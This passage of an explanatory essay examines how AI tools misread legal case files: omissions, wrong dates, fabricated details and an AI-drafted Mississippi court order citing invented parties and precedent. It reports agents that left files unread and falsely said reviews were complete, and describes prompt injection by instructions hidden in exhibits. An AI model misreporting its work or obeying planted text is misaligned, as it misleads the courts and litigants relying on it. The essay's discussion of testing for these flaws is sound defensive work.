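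The measuring tools are also imperfect. To test them, the researchers trained and paid four undergraduates to extract the checklist items from 40 long expert summaries. The work took 160 hours and produced 5,442 item-level annotations, along with several hundred judgments on comparisons, residual facts and style. Three annotators worked separately on the ten longest summaries, and their average agreement on the checklist score was 83.6 out of 100. GPT-5's extractions from the same kind of text scored 72.2 against the human ones, and the best open model, GPT-oss 20B, scored 69.2. The researchers used open models to mark the main test, so even a perfect summary would probably have scored well below 100. The annotators also started from GPT-5's extractions and corrected them, which may have made the two sets look more alike.

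The scores can also make a model look better than it is, because a fact that both the expert and the model leave out changes neither precision nor recall. A missing detail about the lawyers counts as much as a missing ruling. The results are good evidence that omissions outnumber false statements in these summaries and increase with length, but they don't measure how often a summary would mislead a court.

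### What newer models have changed

Models now get near-perfect results on tests that hide a single sentence in a long document, according to *SCOUT* (2026), which also describes windows of a million tokens as standard among leading models. Combining many facts is harder. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 began to do worse on a counting and sorting task once the text passed about 40,000 tokens, or 80 pages, even though its window could hold a million. Harder questions can also lower scores when the length stays the same. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), which kept its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens, models that had done well on the easy versions scored far lower on the harder ones.

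Longer texts still lower scores, though much less for the best models. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on texts from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. On average, a model's score over the full range was 24.3% lower than its score over lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The drop was only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 but 60.5% for one weaker model. A model can also score well overall and do badly on one kind of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro led up to 128,000 tokens, but its retrieval score fell by 41.5%. The researchers left out open-ended summaries because they considered automatic scoring of long ones too unreliable, so we can't assume the same progress on the task tested in GAVEL.

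Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, tested something closer to the Orme problem. In one task, the model receives 700 short memos and has to find the 15 that conflict with the rest. No conflict is visible in a single memo. For example, one memo has Ms Lee teaching a course and another gives her a Monday slot, which together contradict a third that puts the course's teacher on Friday. In another task, the model has to find the five people out of 160 who meet every condition in a query, using evidence from documents totalling about 120,000 tokens. An answer counts only if the whole set is right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got these results with different ways of reading:

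| Way of reading | Exactly the right 5 people | Exactly the right 15 memos |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text at once | 58% | 44% |
| Search by meaning (ReAct) | 32% | 6% |
| Pieces handed to separate model calls (RLM) | 44% | 92% |
| File-opening agent (OpenCode) | 56% | 10% |
| File-opening agent (mini-swe-agent) | 42% | 100% |

Mini-swe-agent found all the conflicts every time and OpenCode almost never did, although the two file-opening agents used the same model and had similar tools. Mini-swe-agent collected the facts from all the memos into a table and wrote a short program to compare them, while OpenCode often reread the memos or checked overlapping groups of them. Search by meaning did worst because it brought up related memos without completing the chain between them, and it would miss the landlord's letter for the same reason. A table of every address and date in the Orme file, with the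 source of each, would put the posting of the notice next to the date of the move. However, the memos are artificial and tidy, and real witness statements don't fit neatly into a table. No way of reading was best at everything, so a court would have to test the whole product on its own kind of file rather than rely on the model's name.

Agents also often don't open every file. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 recent models sets of files to review, such as a software team's backlog or a collection of mathematical proofs, with a few defects planted in them. All the files would have fitted into the models' context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file. In just over half of those incomplete runs, the agent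 falsely reported that the review was complete. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the unread files. Agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't.

The researchers designed these tasks to be demanding and mostly used software files, so the rates may not hold for legal work. Whatever the exact rate, a court's software could address the problem by measuring coverage from the log of the agent's actions, as the researchers did, and showing the judge a list of documents the agent didn't open.

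Such a list wouldn't catch every omission. *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes a GPT-5.5 agent that opened all seven documents in a loan matter and wrote a memo on the borrower's obligations. The memo left out the formula for the earnings figure those obligations depended on, and two caps, of 15% and $7.5 million.

### Why an omission is so hard to see

A judge who doubts a statement in a summary can follow its source link, but missing information "leaves no output span to inspect" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). Suppose the summary of the Orme file reads: "Tarn posted a default notice on 7 May 2024. Ms Orme says she did not receive it." Both sentences are accurate, and both links lead to the right passages. A clerk could check every word and approve the summary without learning that Ms Orme had moved.

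Omissions are also common. Lin (2026) reports in *OmitEHR* that they are now the most frequent failure found in evaluations of AI summaries of patient records, much the same records that disability agencies read. Tools that list the legal issues in judgments also leave some out, and the UK form for marking AI summaries of asylum interviews includes a criterion for omissions.

A second LLM used as a checker also tends to miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed, added or altered one fact in AI-style notes of medical consultations. They then had LLM checkers score each flawed note and the correct version against the transcript. Eight versions of the checker gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing, where guessing would give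 50%. The checkers ran without extended reasoning, as cheap commercial ones often do. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap when a small model reviewed answer lists. It caught 70.6% of the wrong entries that the researchers had added and 10.0% of the right ones they had deleted. With stronger reviewers, the gap changed in size but did not reverse.

It is less clear that people share this weakness. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, suggests that omissions may be especially hard for clinicians to spot, because they have to notice what is absent. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of other errors. Those doctors could use their medical training to judge what a message should contain. A judge who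 knows the law might ask where Ms Orme was living when the notice arrived, but can't know from the summary that a landlord wrote a letter.

The most promising remedy is for the software to extract the facts from the source and then look for each one in the summary, rather than ask whether anything is missing. When Fox and colleagues did this in separate steps, their system flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the complete ones. When a single prompt covered both steps, it flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both methods did far better than guessing but still missed most omissions. If the same kind of model extracts the facts from the same 600 pages, it can also overlook the same letter.

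Lin's program instead builds the list from summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs were common. It learns which sentences clinicians tend to include and points out any that an AI summary doesn't cover. Checking a summary takes under 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents. An agency with years of staff-written case summaries could try the same method. It would probably work well for facts that matter in most cases, such as the date of a diagnosis or the amount of a loan. It would be less likely to pick out the landlord's letter that decides this loan dispute, because such letters rarely matter in loan disputes.

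## From passage to stated fact: misreadings and fabrications

Even when a tool finds the landlord's letter and the right sentence is in the LLM's context window, the LLM may copy the wrong date from nearby text, drop the word "not" or invent a detail.

An LLM writes an entry one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, based on its instructions, the file and the words it has already produced, and the software picks one. Tarn's letter contains three dates: 19 June, when Tarn wrote it; 1 June, the date of the faulty statement; and 30 May, when Ms Orme paid the £400. After the words "Date of payment:", "30 May" should get most of the probability, but the other two dates get some. Software that picks at random in proportion to the probabilities will occasionally print one of the wrong dates. If a wrong date has the highest probability, the tool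 will make the same mistake nearly every time.

The table gives an example of each common error. The Orme file contains no ruling, so one row uses a hypothetical in which a judge ordered Ms Orme to pay £2,850 and an appeal court set that order aside.

| Error | Wrong entry | Right entry |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person, date or sum | Ms Orme paid £400 on 19 June 2024 | She paid it on 30 May 2024 |
| Lost negation | Ms Orme received a default notice before Tarn sued | Ms Orme says she did not receive one |
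| Allegation reported as a finding | Ms Orme agreed to a £250 fee | Tarn alleges this and Ms Orme denies it |
| Wrong speaker | Ms Orme says she left 14 Mill Lane on 28 April | A landlord says so |
| Superseded document | The balance is £3,250 | Tarn corrected it to £2,850 |
| Outcome reversed | The appeal court ordered Ms Orme to pay £2,850 | The appeal court set that order aside |
| Inference stated as fact | Ms Orme did not tell Tarn that she had moved | The file does not show whether she told Tarn |
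| Empty field filled | Interest rate: 19.9% | Not stated |

The interest rate is a clear fabrication. The entry about not telling Tarn is borderline, because the file suggests it but doesn't state it. The rest are misreadings.

### Wrong names, dates and sums

These errors are hard to notice because the wrong answer usually has the right form, such as a date in a date field. *Challenges for Information Extraction from Dialogue in Criminal Law* (Hong, Voss and Manning, 2021) reports this problem in transcripts of California parole hearings, where commissioners decide whether to release people serving life sentences. The researchers had 35,105 transcripts, averaging about 18,500 words, and tested how well several kinds of software extracted 11 facts that matter to parole. When their question-answering models failed, they most often gave a wrong answer of the right type. For the number of years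 a prisoner had served, a model might return "15 years to life", which is the sentence, or the two years that someone had spent in a gang.

The best F1 score was 0.94 for an education test result, which has a distinctive format (10.5, for example), but only 0.42 for the year of the latest disciplinary report and 0.28 for the years served. No model scored above 0.53 on the psychologist's risk rating, even though the answer is always "low", "moderate", "high" or a step in between. Hong and colleagues suspect this is because the same words also come up when commissioners discuss separate topics such as mental illness. Today's LLMs would almost certainly do better than these older models, but case files still contain many dates and sums that could fit the same field.

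Even one sentence can contain several possible answers to the same question. Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, used LLMs to extract details from Slovak judgments, including 200 descriptions of drunk driving. In one, a man drove at 22:05, and police tested his breath at 22:08 and again at 22:42, with different results. If a form has one box for the time and one for the alcohol level, it isn't obvious which time and result to enter. After the researchers revised their definitions and instructions, the share of values extracted correctly rose from 52% to 70%. Unclear questions probably caused some of the apparent misreadings.

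Running the tool twice won't necessarily reveal such errors. Researchers often measure agreement between two readers with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the readers agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. If they agree in 80% of cases and chance would produce 50%, κ is 0.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave fairly consistent but often wrong answers about why police had checked the driver. Two runs had a κ of 0.67 with each other but 0.12 with the reference answers, which is little better than chance.

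### Who said it, and whether anyone proved it

When a summary shortens Ms Orme's sentence about the default notice, it can lose the word "not" and still read smoothly. The altered sentence also fits ordinary experience, since most people receive their post. An LLM's predictions draw on such general patterns as well as on the file, which is a plausible but unproven cause of lost negations.

Only the heading of the claim form marks Tarn's sentence about the fee as an allegation, and a tool that reads the file in pieces may process the sentence without the heading. Judgments pose a similar problem, because judges usually describe both sides' versions before deciding between them. *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes UK employment decisions in which the parties' accounts are mixed with the tribunal's reasoning. The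 researchers used GPT-4 to separate the facts from the claims and the reasons for the decision.

Sometimes the form an LLM has to fill in allows no correct answer. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025), a study of French custody rulings, used an LLM to fill in fields such as whether the father had a history of abusing the child, with true and false as the only options. If the mother alleges abuse, the father denies it and the court makes no finding, "true" records the allegation as fact, while "false" leaves no record that it was made. A better form would have separate fields for the allegation, the response and the court's finding.

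A tool can also attribute a statement to the wrong person. Ms Orme and Tarn's clerk both write "I" in their witness statements, and only the headings show which of them is speaking. In a 40-page statement, the heading may be thousands of tokens away from the sentence the tool extracts, which probably makes mistakes more likely. Hearings are harder still, because people often state facts about each other. In one parole hearing, a commissioner told a prisoner that he had taken some college classes, which the prisoner hadn't mentioned in his own account of his life. If a summary attributed the commissioner's statement to the prisoner, he would get credit or blame for something he never said.

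Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) warned in *Belief in the Machine* that legal judgments could be affected if models fail to separate what a person believes from what is true. The published version of their study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. They corrected the belief instead of confirming that the user held it. But when the belief was someone else's ("Mary believes that..."), the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older ones.

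That is fairly reassuring for courts, because most questions about a case file concern what someone else said. A witness statement falls in between, since it is in the first person but the witness isn't using the tool.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, investigated why models make this mistake. They gave ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) 1,000 statements, half of them false, in 18 phrasings such as "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. With "I believe", average accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap grew to 49 points with "I am certain", which is worrying because witnesses are often certain and wrong. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was instead 14 points lower for true statements.

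The models seem to have answered whether X was true instead of the question they were asked. In a sample of their written reasoning, the models mainly checked the claim itself in 43% of answers. When the claim was false, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. For four common phrasings, including "I believe" and "I think", adding an instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, while an instruction to check facts lowered it to 37%.

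The same tendency could hide evidence in an asylum case. If an applicant gives the wrong date for an election, the decision-maker may want to ask why, but won't see the error in a summary that silently substitutes the correct date. Instructing the model to report what each person says, without judging whether it is true, is a simple precaution. But Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading closed models or long documents, so a court would need to try the instruction on its own files.

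### Old figures and reversed outcomes

Exhibit A in the Orme file matches the question "What is the balance due?" almost word for word, so a search may return it without Tarn's later letter, in which case the error is almost inevitable. If both documents are in the context window, a current LLM has a good chance of answering correctly, particularly since Tarn calls £2,850 the "correct balance". Many corrections are less explicit. For example, a second medical report may give a different diagnosis without mentioning the first.

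French appeal rulings on custody often recount several earlier rulings, some of which a court later changed or reversed. The law students who worked for Zambrano struggled to tell which decision was in force just before the appeal, and the LLM also did worse on that question than on the result of the appeal.

Reversed outcomes probably have a similar cause. An appeal court may spend pages confidently setting out the lower court's reasoning and then reject it in a few lines. A summary that draws too heavily on the longer passage will attribute the rejected reasoning to the appeal court. The wording of orders can also be confusing. For example, "The court dismisses the appeal against the refusal to set aside the judgment" means that the original judgment stands.

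*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests whether models recognise such errors. Its researchers, mostly at Seoul National University, wrote 1,414 yes-or-no items based on real Korean court decisions. The items cover four tasks: summarising a judgment, choosing relevant precedents, identifying the legal issues and linking evidence to claims. For most items, a model receives a source text and must judge whether a given statement about it is correct. Each false statement contains a particular kind of flaw, such as an invented case number, a law that doesn't apply or a missing finding. Other items test whether the answer changes when the researchers repeat or reword the question, push a wrong view, or change someone's gender or nationality. Three Korean lawyers reviewed the items.

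The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. These are the results for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Overall | Invented content | Wrong law | Pressure towards a wrong view | Missing content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
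| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| A.X 3.1 Light | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The better models were good at rejecting invented content but much worse at detecting missing content, which is consistent with the evidence on omissions from long files. Choosing precedents was the hardest task, with an average score of 0.53 across all models, and summarising judgments was the easiest, at 0.70.

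One item did involve a reversed outcome. The Supreme Court of Korea had held a mortgage contract void because one party lacked the mental capacity to make it, and it rejected the appeal court's reasoning and sent the case back. A false summary stated that the Supreme Court had upheld that reasoning, and reduced mental capacity to something like a fixed IQ threshold. A.X 3.1 Light, a Korean model, accepted the summary as correct.

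This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because A.X 3.1 Light may well have accepted almost any statement. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.34 overall, and a model that accepts every statement would score 0.33 if half of them were true. *TriBench-Ko* doesn't name any stronger model that accepted the reversed ruling.

The test also doesn't show how often a model would reverse an outcome in its own summary, because the models only judged statements people had prepared. They had at most 64 tokens for an answer, which left little room to reason first. The results for prompts worded to favour a wrong view are probably more useful for everyday work. GPT-5.4 scored 0.83 on these, compared with 0.93 on invented content. A clerk who asks "Why did the court uphold the decision?" may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks what the court decided.

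### Details that nobody wrote

The Orme file does not show why the notice went to Ms Orme's old address. Many readers would conclude that she didn't tell Tarn about her move, but she may have told Tarn, and the clerk may have used an old record. An LLM can easily supply the missing explanation, because the texts it learns from are full of explanations that connect one event to the next. A judge might then blame Ms Orme for the failed delivery on the basis of a fact that neither side had put forward.

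A model's opinion can get into a summary in the same way. In the Korean mortgage case, GPT-4o accepted a summary that argued for treating the contract as voidable (valid until someone cancels it) because this would be a more balanced result. The summary added a legal argument to what should have been a neutral account of the ruling, though it didn't invent an event or a date.

Empty fields lead to fabrication more directly. Most documents give a number after the words "Interest rate:", so a model is likely to produce one even when the file doesn't state the rate. Instructions can make this worse. Zambrano's prompt told the model to "Answer all fields" and asked for the monthly child support as a whole number, with no option for an amount that the ruling didn't state. To follow those instructions, a model has to enter zero or make up a figure, and a reader may mistake either for the court's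 order. Designers can reduce the risk by adding "not stated" as an option and requiring a quotation for every other answer.

In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found far more fabrications than misreadings in summaries of long texts. They gave models 16 recent novels, averaging about 100,000 tokens, and asked 814 questions that called for a short summary. An LLM then checked every sentence of the answers. Across six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 95% of the errors were additions without support in the source and 5% were distortions of something in it. Of the distortions, 54% were wrong relations, such as an incorrect verb, and 45% were wrong names, numbers or pronouns.

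The figure of 95% is probably too high. To save money and make the checking more accurate, Deng and colleagues compared each answer with only the 4,000-token passage behind the question. The model had read the whole book, so a true detail from another chapter could count as an unsupported addition. Sentences that matched none of the passage's main points failed the check most often, which fits this explanation because sentences about other chapters would match none of those points.

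The task also affects the balance between misreadings and fabrications. The question-answering models in the parole study could only return words from the transcript, so they could pick the wrong date but couldn't invent one. A tool that writes freely can do both. If a court's tool has to copy a passage for each fact, most of its remaining errors are likely to be misreadings, such as putting a genuine quotation in the wrong field. Fabrication is a greater risk when the tool writes a summary in its own words.

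Models that reason at length before answering may add less unsupported material, but they may also leave more out. Deng and colleagues compared a version of Alibaba's Qwen model trained for reasoning with the ordinary version. The reasoning model's share of supported sentences was about 13 percentage points higher, but its recall was about 7 points lower. Both models are old now, and one pair can't establish a general rule.

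### Text planted to steer the model

A party could also try to cause an error on purpose by adding an instruction to an exhibit, such as one to report that Ms Orme received the notice. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because an LLM receives its instructions and the case file as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to treat the file as material to read rather than as orders, but that training can fail.

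A planted instruction in white or tiny type would be invisible to most human readers, but software that takes text directly from a digital document would still pick it up. Using OCR on an image of the page would remove white text on a white background, but not an ordinary-looking sentence on page 300 that nobody else reads. Each side in a dispute has a motive to influence the summary, so a court should test its tool with planted instructions before using it on real files. Otherwise, a false entry caused by one might look like any other misreading.

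### Do people read better?

People mix up dates and overlook corrections too, so a tool's error rate means little without a human rate for comparison. Zambrano provides one, using a reference set of 500 custody rulings that the author, a law professor at Nîmes University, had read and labelled. Third-year law students and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had to identify where each child was to live, both under the trial court's decision and after the appeal. The students had detailed guidelines and daily supervision, while the model had prompts ranging from about 340 to 1,400 tokens.

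| Outcome | Students, F1 | Llama, shortest prompt, F1 | Llama, longest prompt, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court: father | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Trial court: shared | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Trial court: mother | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Appeal court: father | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Appeal court: shared | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Appeal court: mother | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The students and the model identified the appeal outcomes about equally well. The trial court's decisions were harder to identify, and on these the model did at least as well as the students with the shortest prompt and clearly better with the longest. Neither was reliable on everything. The students missed 40% of the cases in which the trial court had placed the child with the father, and the model missed 38% of the trial court's shared-custody decisions with the shortest prompt.

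The comparison has some weaknesses. One person set all the reference answers, and the students' scores on trial outcomes cover 359 decisions while the model's cover 490. The students worked for course credit, and an experienced family-court clerk would probably have done better. Zambrano also checked only the outcomes, not the model's answers about abuse, neglect or addiction, which are closer to what a judge needs from a case file.

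Still, the results count against a general claim that machines read worse than people. A model that now lags well behind the best ones matched or beat law students on a clearly defined question about a finished ruling. But *Lawma*, which covers 260 legal classification tasks of the kind researchers usually give to trained assistants, found that GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally fell short of what legal work requires. Small models with a little extra training on the tasks did far better. The two commercial models are now old, so the finding is better evidence of the value of testing each task separately than of what today's models can do.

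The right answer isn't always clear to people either. In the parole study, trained annotators almost always agreed on whether the district attorney had attended and opposed release (κ of 0.99), but they agreed less on the prisoner's earliest possible parole date (κ of 0.61). In the Slovak study, two law students recorded the same licence status for a drunk driver in 18% of cases under the first instructions and 74% under the revised ones, though practice may also have helped. Some apparent misreadings, by people or by software, come from badly defined fields.

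Two runs of the same model are more likely to share a mistake than two human readers are. Zambrano's students often disagreed about the trial court's decision (κ of 0.64), so comparing two students' answers would reveal many of their mistakes. If an agency uses one model and one set of instructions for thousands of files, an error about what counts as the "date of notice" can affect all of them.

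## How a reading error reaches the decision

A wrong date in a list of facts does no harm until a person or a program acts on it, and many wrong dates never matter. Those that do can trigger a legal rule, change how the decision-maker interprets the other evidence, be repeated in the written reasons, or make an honest witness look unreliable.

### From a wrong entry to a wrong result

Many legal tests depend on a single value, and a clerk or a program can apply them without reading anything else. For example, a Social Security claimant who earns more than $1,690 a month usually fails at the first of the agency's five steps. If a tool reads monthly earnings of $1,200 as $1,700, the claim ends there, and nobody considers the medical evidence, however strong it is. The opposite mistake, reading $1,700 as $1,200, is less likely to be noticed, because the claimant has little reason to complain.

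A wrong value is harder to spot when the tool also applies the rule, as with the "this has been satisfied" messages at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Unless the screen shows the date or place the message is based on, staff have nothing to compare with the file.

An error can also affect how someone reads unrelated evidence. Suppose the summary of the Orme file opens with "Ms Orme agreed to a £250 fee", although she denies it. When the judge then reads her defence, she seems to be going back on her word. Her statement that she never received a default notice now looks like another convenient denial, although the fee has no bearing on the notice. The judge may not mention the fee when explaining why Tarn wins, so nobody reading the ruling could tell that the error contributed.

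Three barristers raised a similar concern about two Home Office asylum tools in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned. One tool summarises interviews and the other searches information about applicants' home countries. Both write new text instead of just indexing the originals, and the barristers warned that they "funnel, filter and regurgitate important facts". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, would make this worse.

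Errors pass into written reasons when someone drafts a ruling from the summary. A careless line in the summary, such as "Tarn sent the notice to Ms Orme's address on 7 May", then becomes a finding of the court. Later readers will cite the ruling rather than the clerk's statement and the landlord's letter.

Extraction errors can also create false inconsistencies, as mistranslations do, and these matter most where a case rests on one person's word. Suppose an asylum applicant gives the same dates for the same five events in four documents. If a tool extracts all 20 dates and gets each one right 98% of the time, it will make at least one mistake in about 33% of such files, and in more of them if applicants have given more accounts. Each wrong date will usually conflict with three correct ones, so an error that might have gone unnoticed in a single document looks like a contradiction in her story.

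Since the REAL ID Act of 2005, a US immigration judge who considers all the circumstances may disbelieve an asylum applicant because of an inconsistency that doesn't go to the heart of the claim. A wrong date for a minor event could therefore count against her. A judge who doubts her about the date may also doubt her account of an arrest or a beating for which there is no other evidence.

### How many files contain an error

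Suppose a tool extracts n facts from a file, each is right with probability p, and the errors are independent. All of them are right with probability pⁿ, so the share of files with at least one error is

1 − pⁿ

A tool that extracts each fact correctly with probability p = 0.98 would make at least one mistake in about 40% of files with n = 25 facts (1 − 0.98²⁵).

Most of those mistakes may be harmless. If only five of the 25 facts are material, the share of files with an error in a material fact is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Even an error in a material fact may not change the outcome. If the tool records that Ms Orme moved on 29 April instead of 28 April, she had still left before Tarn posted the notice on 7 May. If it records 28 May, Tarn probably wins. If half of the errors in material facts would change the result, about 5% of files would be decided wrongly unless someone caught the error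 first.

These figures hold only if material facts are as easy to extract as the rest, which is doubtful. The models that Dou and colleagues tested did much better on filing dates than on court rulings and the events behind a claim, which suggests that the facts a judge most needs are often the hardest to extract. The errors may also cluster in a few difficult files. In the table, average accuracy stays at 98% and only the distribution of errors changes.

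| Where the errors fall | Files with any error in 25 facts | Files with an error in 5 material facts |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all facts and files | 40% | 10% |
| Only in material facts, which are right 90% of the time | 41% | 41% |
| Mostly in the hardest tenth of files (84.5% accuracy there, 99.5% elsewhere) | 20% | 8% |

The tools in the first two rows have the same advertised accuracy, but the second makes a material error in about four times as many files. An agency that buys a tool based on its overall accuracy can't tell which of the two it is getting.

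In the third row, clustering halves the share of files with an error, but the errors fall mostly on files that are hard to read. About 57% of the hard files have an error in a material fact, compared with 2.5% of the others. Hard files are likely to contain handwritten notes, interpreted interviews or years of medical records, so the same groups of people would bear most of the mistakes.

Because errors cluster, an agency could also reduce them by having staff read the hardest files. If staff could pick out the hard tenth in advance and read those files without error, they would prevent material errors in about 70% of the files that would otherwise have them. The gain would be smaller in practice, because staff make mistakes and can't always tell which files are hard. It would still make sense to send badly scanned or translated files to a person first.

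### *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*

In July 2025 a federal court in Mississippi issued an order containing people, quotations and events that were not in the case file. A law clerk had used an AI tool to help draft the order. Although the tool did more than read the file, this is probably the best-documented example of a ruling that included invented facts about a case.

The dispute concerned House Bill 1193, a state law passed in April 2025. It bars public schools and universities from requiring diversity training, running diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, and engaging in listed "divisive concepts" about race, sex and similar subjects. Institutions that break it can lose state funding. Teachers, students, parents and organisations sued in June, arguing that the law was unconstitutionally vague and restricted free speech. They asked Judge Henry Wingate for a temporary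 restraining order, an emergency measure that usually lasts no more than 28 days. To decide whether to grant one, a judge weighs the plaintiffs' chances of winning, whether they would suffer irreparable harm without the order, the balance of harm between the two sides, and the public interest.

The order of 20 July blocked parts of the law. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, among them the Mississippi Library Association and a student union. It listed as defendants two officials whom nobody had sued in those roles. It attributed four phrases to the law that are not in it: "race or sex stereotyping", "race or sex scapegoating", "critical race theory" and "institutional bias". It cited written declarations from four people who do not appear in the record and, in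 the appeal court's words, "may not even exist". It also stated, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled DEI programmes because of the law.

The false party names probably had little bearing on whether to block the law, but the other invented details were relevant. Cancelled programmes would be evidence of harm, and the four declarations might be too. A court deciding whether a law is too vague has to start from its actual words. ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* describes another unsupported statement, that staff at Jackson State University had been told not to discuss gender theory or some accounts of racism. If true, that would have been strong evidence that the law was already restricting speech.

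The state's lawyers reported the errors on 22 July, two days after the order. They didn't need any special technique to find them, because they knew whom the plaintiffs had sued and could look up the law. The plaintiffs did not oppose the request for a correction. On 23 July the court removed the original order from the public docket (the court's list of documents in the case) and replaced it with a version that had a filing stamp of 20 July and a signature dated 22 July.

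The state then asked the court to restore the original alongside the new version and explain what had happened, partly because news reports had already repeated the false statements. Wingate refused on 1 August. He called the mistakes clerical and wrote that "no further explanation is warranted", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

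The corrected order still cited an invented precedent, a 1974 appeal ruling called *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. Reporters couldn't find the ruling, as *AI ruling?* (Vance and Bose, 2025) noted on 28 July, and the appeal court later confirmed that it doesn't exist. The state's lawyers had quickly noticed that the list of parties included people who weren't in the case, but the invented precedent remained in the order even after a news story about it.

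Wingate held a hearing on 5 and 6 August, where the plaintiffs called three witnesses and the state called none. On 18 August, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers, et al. vs. Lynn Fitch, et al* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025), he granted a preliminary injunction, which would block parts of the law until the end of the case. He found the witnesses credible and relied on their testimony about the law's likely effects, so the injunction had its own evidence. But he also wrote that he "generally incorporates by reference" the analysis in the restraining order. Later rulings often adopt earlier ones this way, so a flaw in the first can carry over even if no one writes it out again.

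#### The judge's explanation

On 6 October Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate about the false parties, misquoted law, unsupported facts and unknown declarants. The judge answered on 21 October in a letter to the director of the federal courts' administrative office. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool that searches and summarises, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant to synthesize publicly available information on the docket", and that someone had then filed an early draft by mistake, before the usual checks. He attributed the errors to "a lapse in human oversight". He had used "clerical" to mean a failure to confirm information, not an error in the core legal reasoning or the result.

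He also said that a second law clerk now reviews every draft independently, and that staff print each cited case and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule should expose a precedent that doesn't exist, since there would be nothing to print. The letter includes no similar rule for evidence, so an invented declaration would get through unless the second clerk looked for it in the case file. Attaching each cited declaration to the draft would be a simple way to prevent that.

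The letter is the main evidence of what the AI did, but it doesn't include the clerk's instructions to Perplexity or the tool's answers, and it doesn't establish which errors came from the tool and which from the clerk. It also doesn't make clear whether the tool received the court documents or searched the web for information about them. Adding 11 plaintiffs with the complaint in its context window would be a serious reading failure, but if the tool had only news stories and web pages, it may have mixed up this lawsuit with other disputes about the same law.

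It's also unclear whether the AI influenced the result. At the appeal hearing on 31 August 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, said that Wingate had made his decision before the AI draft existed, the Star Herald reported. "It's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order, he added (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). One of the appeal judges asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). McDuff's account is plausible, since judges often decide first and have a clerk draft the reasons. But if he is right, part of the explanation the public received for the order was not the judge's own.

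#### The appeal ruling

On 22 October 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction and sent the case to a different judge because of "extraordinarily grave errors". It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanctions (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it. Judge Catharina Haynes agreed with the result but joined only the final paragraph, so the harsh criticism of Wingate comes from two of the three judges.

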